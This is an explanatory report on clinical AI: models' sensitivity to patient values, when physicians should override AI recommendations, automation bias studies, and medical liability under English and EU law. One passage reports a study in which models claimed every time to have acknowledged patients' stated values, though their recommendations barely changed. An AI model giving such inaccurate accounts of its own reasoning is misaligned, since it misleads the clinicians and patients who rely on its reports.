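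A physician who gets the same answer from a model twice hasn't learned whether other physicians would agree. Most of the models had priorities within the range found among the physicians, so their advice wouldn't be unusual coming from one physician. But a hospital that relied on one model would apply the same priorities to every patient, whereas patients who see different physicians get advice based on different priorities.

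The estimates of these priorities are fairly uncertain because they depend on labels showing which values each option promotes or violates. When physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. The finding that models repeat their answers doesn't depend on the labels.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested more directly whether models respond to what patients say. Four models received two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case came either with a patient's stated preference, such as quality of life over length of life, or with none. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

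All four models reported every time that they had acknowledged the patient's values. But those values shifted their ratings by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, and not always in the expected direction. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved as expected in every relevant test, and Gemini 3 Pro's did in 62.5%. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't make it more responsive to them.

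A small shift can be appropriate, because someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever his preferences. The study was also a small pilot that relied on the models' ratings of themselves, and newer models have since appeared. Still, it shows why a physician shouldn't be reassured by a phrase like "given your preference for fewer side effects". She can start a new conversation, give the model the opposite preference and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, either the medical facts support the same recommendation for both preferences or the model isn't taking the patient's preference into account, and she should find out which.

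The models also differed when the patient had stated no preference. GPT-5.2 gave its recommendations an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes proposed labels that would disclose such tendencies, including whether a tool favours saving costs, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. One label per model might be too crude, since GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case.

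### Predicting preferences or asking about them

Other systems estimate what a patient would want. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of 67 studies on AI for measuring or predicting patients' values. Most applications were theoretical or early prototypes, and few helped patients think about their own priorities. Di Palma and colleagues argue that AI may suggest questions or possible priorities, but must not replace the patient's own account when she is able to give one. A model might correctly predict that Mrs K fears a stroke more than a bleed, but her physician can ask her directly.

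Predicting a patient's preferences can be more useful when the patient can't communicate. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) reviewed 16 articles on this use and found more arguments against it than for it, although the number of arguments doesn't show which side is stronger.

AI may be better suited to preparing patients to discuss their treatment than to choosing it for them. In a feasibility study, *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026), a language model appeared to help patients think about their treatment preferences and prepare to see their care team. Rheumatologists found most of its output acceptably safe, but agreement on treatment recommendations was low.

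### What only the patient can tell her physician

Even with an accurate tool and good estimates of every risk, Mrs K's physician has to learn several things from Mrs K herself:

- which outcomes matter to her, including any the tool doesn't predict, such as whether she could go on living at home
- how much worse one outcome would be than another, and how much risk she is willing to take to avoid it
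- whether she could keep up the treatment, and who would notice if she started bleeding
- how much of the decision she wants to make herself, since some patients prefer to leave more of it to their physician
- whether her answers have changed since the last time anyone asked

The physician also has to find out what Mrs K pictures when she compares the two risks. Her last bleed was in the gut, and she may assume that another would be similar. But anticoagulants can also cause bleeding in the brain, which can be as disabling as the stroke she fears. If disability is what she dreads, the physician should give those bleeds the same weight as strokes and redo the calculation.

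## When departing from the AI's recommendation helps the patient

Mrs K's physician has good reasons not to follow the tool's advice to start an anticoagulant immediately. People who think physicians should rarely override a well-tested tool accept that such cases exist. They argue that physicians believe they have found one far too often, so their overrides introduce more mistakes than they remove.

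The first evidence for this came from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgment with fixed formulas for predicting outcomes such as recovery from mental illness or success in training. He found about 20 studies, and the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one. By 1989, when Meehl reviewed the subject again with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, there were nearly 100 studies and the result had hardly changed.

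One might expect clinicians to do best when they can see the formula's answer and correct it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study in which clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain dysfunction.

| | Right without the formula's answer | Right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
| More experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
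| The formula alone | 83% | |

Seeing the answer helped both groups, but both would have done better by just repeating it. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a clinician may weigh them differently when she is tired or has just seen a memorable case.

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel now make the same argument about AI in a *JAMA* article, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. They say that keeping humans involved may eventually make clinical performance worse, because AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI.

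Most physicians and medical students seem to favour the physician's judgement when it conflicts with an AI's. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 18 studies in which most respondents (64–86%) said physicians would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague if they disagreed with an AI. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students thought the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% thought the algorithm's should.

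For some narrow tasks, though, medicine already uses AI without a physician's check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. Among 900 participants, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they were too rare among the people whose habits it summarises.

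The broken leg is a good reason because anyone can confirm it, the formula didn't use it, and its effect on the outcome is obvious. Mrs K's recent bleed is similar. Her physician's impression that she "seems frail" would be a much weaker reason. Another physician might disagree, the tool may already account for frailty through her age and illnesses, and frailty can raise the risk of stroke as well as bleeding.

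Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many. Every patient is unusual in some way, so a physician who looks for a special circumstance will find one.

A physician who overrides a tool also gets misleading feedback. If she goes against its advice and withholds an anticoagulant from 100 patients with a 5% yearly risk of stroke, about 95 of them will have no stroke that year, so nearly every override will seem to have been right. She can't tell which of the other five would have avoided a stroke on the drug.

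A physician who remembers one absurd recommendation from an AI tool may reject later ones that are sensible. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a paper on how people rely on AI, cites research in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it even when its forecasts were better than the alternative.

### How overrides can raise or lower accuracy

Suppose an AI tool and a physician each assess the same 100 patients. The tool is correct for 90 of them and the physician for 80.

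| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both give the same right answer | 76 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 4 |
| They disagree and the AI is right | 14 |
| They disagree and the physician is right | 4 |
| They disagree and neither is right | 2 |

If the physician overrides the tool whenever they disagree, she makes 80 right decisions. If she never overrides it, she makes 90. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, she can expect to correct two of the tool's mistakes but reject seven of its correct recommendations, which leaves 85 right decisions.

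But suppose the physician has some ability to tell which answer is right when she and the tool disagree. She overrides the tool in three of the four cases where she is right and in only one of the 14 where it is right. She now makes 92 right decisions, more than she or the tool could make alone. Choosing between the two answers could give her at most 94, because both are wrong for the other six patients.

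The tool is right in 14 of the 20 disagreements and she is right in four, so overriding helps overall only if she is more than 3.5 times as likely to override the tool when she is right as when it is right. In this example she is about ten times as likely. A physician has to be better at recognising a tool's mistakes when the tool is more accurate. If a newer version were right in 17 of the 20 disagreements and she were right in only one, she would have to be more than 17 times as likely.

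The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of whether overrides help patients. A physician who overrides the tool in four of 100 cases could be helping all four patients or replacing four correct recommendations with worse decisions.

### Following wrong advice

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made some suggestions wrong.

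| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats evidence from a single simulated reading experiment as a warning sign rather than proof of how large the effect is in practice.

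Physicians might do better if they could see how their patients fared. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

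The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
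| Useful drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels affected both what the physicians did and what they thought they had learned. Part of the problem was that they left few "highly sensitive" patients untreated for comparison, only about seven of 30 in the second experiment. They treated 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which gave them a reasonable comparison, but they still thought the drug worked moderately well.

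In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was had a detectable effect on how often they treated each group. A physician therefore can't assume that her general scepticism about AI protects her.

The task was artificial because only the label distinguished one patient from another. Following the label at first was reasonable, and a real physician would have had other facts to consider. But she would also see outcomes months later, if at all, and her patients would differ in many ways. If physicians miss such a simple pattern when results appear immediately, they are unlikely to discover a tool's mistakes from their own experience.

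### Rejecting right advice

In other experiments, clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals made diagnoses from knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. They recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 80% of the time in the studies that report its accuracy.

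When the AI contradicted them, the clinicians kept their own diagnosis in 72% of cases. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because an AI that is right 80% of the time may be no better than a specialist. But the clinicians were more likely to keep their diagnosis than to switch even when they were wrong and the AI was right. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their diagnosis much more often than they switched.

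Cabitza and colleagues put appropriate reliance at only 28%, but they count a case in which the clinician and the AI are both right only if the clinician becomes more confident after seeing the AI's answer. A radiologist who was already certain of a correct diagnosis could therefore lower the score, so the figure doesn't mean that clinicians responded badly to 72% of the advice. Their accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on average in the pooled results, although the paper's abstract gives the gain as two points.

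Clinicians followed the AI much more often in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's in 395 of these.

| | Cases | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 395 | 95.9% |
| Rejected it | 104 | 31.7% |

The clinicians rejected the AI's advice in 104 cases and were right in 33 of them. In the other 71, their final diagnosis was wrong, though the AI may sometimes have been wrong too. When they rejected the advice, professors of otology were right 42% of the time and senior residents 47%. Junior residents were right in only eight of 48 cases, or 17%, as calculated from these figures. Junior residents, who had the least experience, therefore had the most to gain from rejecting the AI less often.

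The study of physicians and citations described earlier shows that rejecting a model's answers can lower accuracy. Physicians who saw the language model's answers were right in 608 of 736 decisions, or 82.6%. The counts in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* imply that the model was right in 644, or 87.5%. The model helped the physicians greatly, as they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and gave up only 23 right answers, but they would have scored higher still by always following it.

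*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, similarly found that examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct advice led them to fix a mistake in only 8%.

### Physicians and AI together

Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion article in the Hindustan Times, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately. In the example above, a physician with AI would usually make more than 80 right decisions, but most such teams would make no more than the AI's 90.

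The best-known trial with a language model is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave some physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of written cases. These physicians scored 76%, barely above the 74% for those who used only conventional resources, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI listened and suggested diagnoses and questions. The physicians' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it.

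When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they couldn't. This suggests they followed some of its mistakes, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the AI, because physicians without the AI couldn't look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

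Cusacovich and colleagues note that recent gains may depend on training or on how physicians and AI work together, not just on access to a model. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of different ways of combining physicians and AI, similarly suggests that poor collaboration may be a key obstacle to using AI for diagnosis, now that the models perform so well.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but they did no better on average with its help because they gave its output too little weight. Radiologists working with the AI did best when they were unsure and the AI's confidence was high, but its advice made them perform worse when its confidence was low.

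These results support the view that physicians override too often, but most of the experiments leave out the best reason for overriding, which is that the physician knows something the AI doesn't. The physician and the AI usually had the same scan or written case, so the physician couldn't hear about a bleed from the patient or find a letter the AI hadn't seen. The results are therefore mainly evidence about disagreements over how to interpret the same facts.

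### Good and bad reasons to depart

If a physician disagrees with a more accurate tool only because she interprets the same evidence differently, she should usually doubt her own interpretation first. To depart from the recommendation, she needs a reason to think that the tool's usual accuracy doesn't apply in this case or doesn't settle the decision.

| Reason to depart | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
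| A wrong input | The record contains another patient's kidney test | Correct it and run the tool again |
| A decisive fact the tool didn't use | Mrs K bled six weeks ago | Add it if the tool can use it, or take it into account directly |
| A patient unlike those in the validation studies | The patient is on dialysis and the studies left such people out | Rely on evidence that does cover her |
| Conflict with stronger evidence | A new trial shows that the recommended drug is harmful | Follow the stronger evidence |
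| The patient's own aims | The tool ranks treatments by survival, but the patient cares more about comfort | Choose the treatment that fits her aims |

A wrong input justifies departing from the advice only if correcting it changes the recommendation. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a proposed design for hospital software, recommends that when an essential input is missing or out of date, the screen show a notice that no assessment is available rather than a reassuring default or an old score.

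To decide whether a fact is decisive, the physician can ask whether it is true, whether the tool left it out, and whether it would change the right decision for most similar patients. Mrs K's bleed passes all three tests if a letter or her own clear account confirms it. A bruise on her arm probably fails the third. Her age fails the second because the tool already used it.

Medicine already has lists of decisive facts, called contraindications. For example, recent surgery can rule out a clot-dissolving drug for a patient who would otherwise need it. Listing these facts in advance is safer than leaving each physician to find her own, because physicians then have less room to invent exceptions.

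If the patient is unlike those in the validation studies, the physician loses her main reason to rely on the tool. But her own first guess could be even less reliable, because she may have little experience with such patients, so she should look for evidence that covers them or ask a specialist.

Other evidence justifies departing from an AI tool's recommendation only if it is more reliable than the tool for the question at hand. If a tool classifies a lump on a scan as malignant but a biopsy finds only healthy tissue, the physician would normally trust the biopsy. But the needle can miss a tumour, so if the tool is very accurate for lumps of this kind, a second biopsy may be wiser than dismissing the tool's result. One colleague's opinion or one small study would rarely outweigh a well-validated tool.

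The research on formulas compared predictions, not choices about which outcomes matter most, so it is not evidence against departing from a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's aims.

Several common reasons for overriding the AI are much weaker. A physician shouldn't reject a recommendation merely because she can't follow the AI's reasoning, because it was wrong last week or because she has been practising for 30 years. Her confidence isn't a good reason either unless she knows how often she is right when she feels that confident.

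A bad feeling about a patient is harder to judge. An experienced physician may have noticed something, such as a change in the patient's colour or speech, before she can say what it is. It would be foolish to ignore the feeling, but it is a better reason to examine the patient again than to override the tool. If she finds that the patient's speech is slurred, she has a fact that others can confirm. If she finds nothing and the tool has a good record with similar patients, she should usually follow its recommendation.

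### How much doubt is enough

The example of 100 patients treats every mistake as equally bad, but medical mistakes usually differ in how much harm they do. Suppose either the tool or the physician is right. She should depart from the tool's advice if the harm of following it when it is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong, is greater than the harm of rejecting it when it is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right.

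| Recommendation | Harm if she follows wrong advice | Harm if she rejects right advice | Depart if the chance that the advice is wrong is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two similar drugs | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Start a risky drug now, when waiting costs little | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Order an urgent scan for a possible stroke | 1 | 20 | 95% |

Higher stakes can therefore justify overriding the AI more readily or less readily, depending on which mistake would do more harm. Very little doubt is enough to justify delaying a risky drug for a few days, but the physician should be almost certain the AI is wrong before she refuses an urgent scan.

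This changes the result of the earlier example. Of the 18 disagreements in which someone was right, the physician was right in four, or 22%. If all 18 were about starting a risky drug, the 17% threshold would apply, and 22% is above it. Following the tool every time would lead to four serious mistakes, with a total harm of 20, while waiting every time would lead to 14 minor ones, with a total harm of 14. She would do less harm by waiting whenever she disagreed, even though she would be wrong more often.

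This limits the argument for rarely overriding the AI, because most of the evidence for it counts right and wrong answers without weighing the harm each error causes. But physicians can also misuse this reasoning. If Mrs K bleeds on an anticoagulant, her physician will feel responsible, whereas a stroke without one may look like bad luck. A physician who considers only the harm her treatment might cause will withhold treatment too often.

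Reversibility matters for a similar reason. Stopping an anticoagulant won't undo a major bleed, but waiting is easy to reverse as long as Mrs K hasn't had a stroke. On the invented figures used earlier, waiting a week adds only about 0.06 percentage points to her risk of a stroke, a small increase in exchange for finding out whether the source of her bleeding has healed. Waiting a year would add 50 times as much.

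Besides accepting or rejecting the advice, the physician can often repeat a test, call a colleague, or start treatment while she waits for a result. These options are most useful when the new information could change her decision and would arrive before the delay did much harm. A specialist's view on Mrs K's bleed meets both conditions, unlike another blood test that would leave the plan unchanged.

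When a decision is urgent, the physician has less time to find a good reason to depart from the AI's recommendation, and a hurried objection is more likely to be wrong. Hospitals can help by showing each urgent recommendation on the same screen as the facts that would rule it out. If none of those facts applies and the AI has done well in similar emergencies, following the recommendation is usually the better choice.

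People seem to want more safeguards when an AI has more influence over treatment. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, asked a panel at a Swiss hospital how much transparency they would need before accepting different uses of AI. The average rose from 6.5 out of 10 for a chatbot that informs patients to 7.7 for a tool that recommends treatment. In an earlier workshop, 84% considered human review of decisions essential. These findings indicate what people would accept, but they don't show that human review catches mistakes.

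### Getting physicians to think for themselves

Researchers have tested several ways to make people consider AI advice more carefully, such as requiring them to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, making them wait for it, or showing it only if they ask. Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that these designs help, but also make the tool harder to use. This matters in a busy clinic, because physicians may stop using a tool that slows them down.

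Asking for the physician's answer first also has a drawback. The abstract of the review of 52 studies, reproduced in HIFA's *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reports larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first. It also reports that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a non-medical study, people agreed with correct advice more often when it appeared alongside the faces they were comparing.

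This approach and the earlier advice that a physician write down her own diagnosis first protect against different mistakes. Committing to a diagnosis probably makes her less likely to follow the tool when it is wrong, but also less likely to accept its correction when she is wrong. If the tool is much more accurate than she is, the second effect may matter more, in which case average accuracy will be higher when she sees its answer straight away.

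Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's recommendation still makes sense if the physician may know something the tool doesn't, or if a wrong recommendation would be especially harmful. She then has to treat her note as a record of what she thought rather than a position to defend. When the tool disagrees, she can ask herself what finding would change her mind, and then look for it.

Training alone doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had taken a course in using AI. Rajpurkar suggests letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. This could reduce needless disagreements, but it would be dangerous for Mrs K, whose record looks complete.

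Physicians who rarely work without AI may also lose the skill to notice its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which physicians working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine at their hospitals and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study only compared two periods, something else may have caused the drop. Someone still has to notice facts about a patient that the AI didn't take into account, so hospitals that keep physicians in charge have a reason to let them practise without the tool. Supporters of autonomous AI could instead take the drop as a reason to rely on physicians even less.

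A hospital can find out whether overrides are helping its patients by recording the reason for each one and checking later what happened. The proposed software design mentioned above would let physicians pick a reason from a short list instead of writing an explanation. Suppose the tool was wrong in 40 of the 50 cases where physicians overrode it because it lacked a fact, but in only 10 of the 50 where they cited "clinical impression". The hospital should then make the missing facts easier to enter and ask physicians to look for something specific before they act on an impression. It would also have to review some of the recommendations physicians accepted, because a list of overrides doesn't include the mistakes nobody questioned.

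## What physicians are held responsible for

Suppose an AI tool recommends starting Mrs K on the anticoagulant at once, but her physician waits for a specialist's opinion and she has a stroke in the meantime. If she sues, showing that the tool was right will not be enough.

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the physician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and harmed them as a result. *Explaining decisions without explainability?* (McCradden and Stedman, 2024) describes the standard as what a similarly situated physician with similar resources would have done in the same circumstances. A decision can meet this standard and still turn out badly. In England, a physician usually meets it if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the physician did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. The first condition is known as the Bolam test,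 and the second comes from a later case, Bolitho.

If an anticoagulant prevents 65% of strokes, as in the invented figures used earlier, a court might accept that it would probably have prevented this one. The physician's defence would then depend on whether she had good reasons for waiting.

### Blame for following and blame for refusing

Physicians can face a claim whether they follow or reject an AI recommendation. *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a report by Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, says that a doctor who rejects good advice may be accused of negligence, while one who follows bad advice may become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a product she didn't design.

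In one of the report's invented cases, a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, an anticoagulant, for atrial fibrillation has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose, and her GP follows the advice. A week later she is in hospital with a gastrointestinal bleed and needs surgery and intensive care. In another case, a radiologist reassured by an AI system's normal result overlooks an abnormality on a chest X-ray, and the patient's lung cancer goes undiagnosed for six months. Medical Protection argues that the developers should share liability in both cases.

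But in both cases the doctor had a chance to notice the problem. Diarrhoea and vomiting can strengthen warfarin's effect, so a careful GP might have questioned a higher dose whatever the software recommended. The radiologist had the X-ray in front of her. It would be harder to decide whether a doctor was to blame if a software update, made without notice, caused the system to recommend slightly too high a dose for patients whose records gave no cause for concern.

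In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The jurors apparently took a second reading as a sign of care, although the radiologist missed the bleed either way.

Hypothetical cases like this can show which facts affect people's judgements, because researchers can change one fact and keep the rest the same. They are much less useful for predicting how often radiologists would lose in court. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, many claims settle before trial, and in England a judge normally decides clinical negligence claims without a jury. The experiment also can't show whether second readings find more bleeds. If they don't, radiologists would be spending time protecting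 themselves without helping patients.

### Giving clinical reasons instead of the AI's reasons

McCradden and Stedman argue that a physician can justify a decision without explaining how the AI reached its recommendation. They object that heat maps and lists of factors, besides having the weaknesses described earlier, draw attention away from the patient and toward the tool. The existing legal standard is whether the decision was reasonable given everything the physician knew or should have known, and it doesn't depend on such explanations.

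Their first example is a tool that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave hospital. It gives the same prediction for two patients. One lives in the city centre, has private insurance and could easily come back. The other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care when he needs it. A wrong prediction would put the second patient in much more danger. A court might decide that the physician should have taken this into account, so she could reasonably discharge the first patient and keep the second for another day. An explanation of the prediction would add little to her defence of either decision.

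In the other example, a physician enters a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to look for possible diagnoses. McCradden and Stedman compare accepting its answer as definite to clicking on a random search result and treating that as the diagnosis. They suggest she ask whether a similar physician without ChatGPT would consider the proposed decision reasonable, what other evidence supports it, and how its possible harms compare with those of the alternatives.

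Imagining the decision without the AI is a good safeguard against claims a chatbot has made up, but it works less well for a validated tool that detects things physicians can't see. Suppose a tool flags a scan that would look normal to any radiologist. Nobody would order further tests without the tool, but they might be reasonable if studies have shown that the findings it flags in such scans often turn out to be cancer. The physician's reasons for ordering them would then be the tool's record and what she knows about the patient. This is consistent with McCradden and Stedman's broader view that she should rely on all the available evidence.

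Their paper is a commentary on legal principles, and they acknowledge that case law has not yet established a standard of care for using particular AI tools. *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is an interview study with 19 US physicians. One of them drew a similar lesson from testifying in a malpractice case, in which a doctor had consulted a colleague, departed from the guidelines, and was liable for the harm that followed. The witness expected courts to treat a departure based on an AI's opinion in the same way.

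### Who is liable in England and Wales

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges, according to its summary, *FutureProof* (2026).

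Professionals must use reasonable skill and care with AI, as with any other tool. According to Mills & Reeve, they could be negligent if they:

- don't look into a system properly before using it
- don't understand its limitations
- don't tell clients that they are using it
- don't make sure that it has had enough testing for the task
- don't oversee its output.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which applies the Taskforce's statement to medicine, adds that a clinician who doesn't understand a tool well enough will find it harder to show that she used reasonable care. This is consistent with McCradden and Stedman, because a physician can know a tool's limitations without being able to explain an individual output.

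A physician could also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is very good at finding cancers and available at reasonable cost. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the standard of care will change as tools improve and more professionals adopt them. A physician who might have to justify relying on a tool today might have to justify working without it in a few years.

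Others can often be liable as well as the physician. An employer can be liable for an employee's careless use of AI. An NHS trust also has its own duty to its patients, which it can't pass on to a supplier, so it can't escape a claim over a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. It may be able to recover some of the compensation from the developer afterwards.

Suing the developer directly is harder for a patient. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so a patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the Act probably covers only physical goods. Clyde & Co think a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product and a chatbot probably wouldn't. For software alone, the patient would generally have to prove that the developer was negligent. Whittaker says the developer of an application for a specific purpose is likely to be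 liable for foreseeable harm, but the maker of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses it could not foresee.

Medical Protection warns that doctors could be "wholly liable" when they follow a wrong suggestion, which is possible if following it was careless. But Clyde & Co explain that a physician who reasonably relied on a well-tested tool would argue that she breached no duty, and if the court agreed, the claim against her would fail. The gap in the law may then hurt the patient more than the physician, since the patient could be left with an injury and a difficult case against a software company. Medical Protection's worry is still understandable, because defending a claim can be stressful and expensive even for a doctor who wins.

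Medical Protection wants the UK to make AI developers strictly liable, as the EU is about to do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, counts software as a product. If a case is too technically complex for a patient to prove that the software was defective or caused the harm, a court may presume whichever the patient cannot prove, provided it is at least probable. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, planned to consult on product liability in the second half of 2026. The UK health department said in June that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on liability for AI, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

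### Oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most AI medical devices are in this class because an outside body must assess them before sale. A few low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may not be classed as high-risk.

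Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output. Under Article 26, hospitals and other organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that told its physicians to oversee a tool without training them would not meet this requirement.

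These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also relaxed the duty to train staff, so organisations must now support the development of their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The rules for AI in medical devices could change again before 2028, because the European Commission has proposed regulating it mainly through medical device law.

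Article 86 of the Act gives patients a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but it covers only Annex III systems, which include software for emergency triage and for deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. Most tools that recommend a diagnosis or treatment are high-risk because they are medical devices, so Mrs K probably couldn't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of her recommendation. The right is therefore narrower than it may seem from *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026), which states that the Act gives patients legal grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations.

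EU data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that this right rarely helps patients, because a physician usually makes the final decision. Human oversight is meant to protect patients, but it can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation, even if the physician simply accepted the AI's recommendation.

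Neither law specifies what a good explanation contains. Ankolekar suggests telling the patient what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are.

### What professional bodies add

Phillips (2026) notes in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that courts consider professional guidance when they decide what reasonable care requires. That guidance could matter a great deal because there are few court decisions about medical AI.

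The radiology statements described earlier differ, though, in what they require of radiologists. A radiologist who knew a tool's error rates but couldn't explain one of its outputs would satisfy the 2018 Canadian paper but break the French rule.

General professional standards also apply to doctors' use of AI, even where they don't mention it. The General Medical Council's standards for UK doctors, in force since 2024, require them to work within the limits of their competence and keep clear, accurate records. Those records should usually include the doctor's decisions, the information she gives the patient, and any relevant concerns or preferences the patient expresses. A doctor who wrote only "AI recommended anticoagulant" would leave out most of this.

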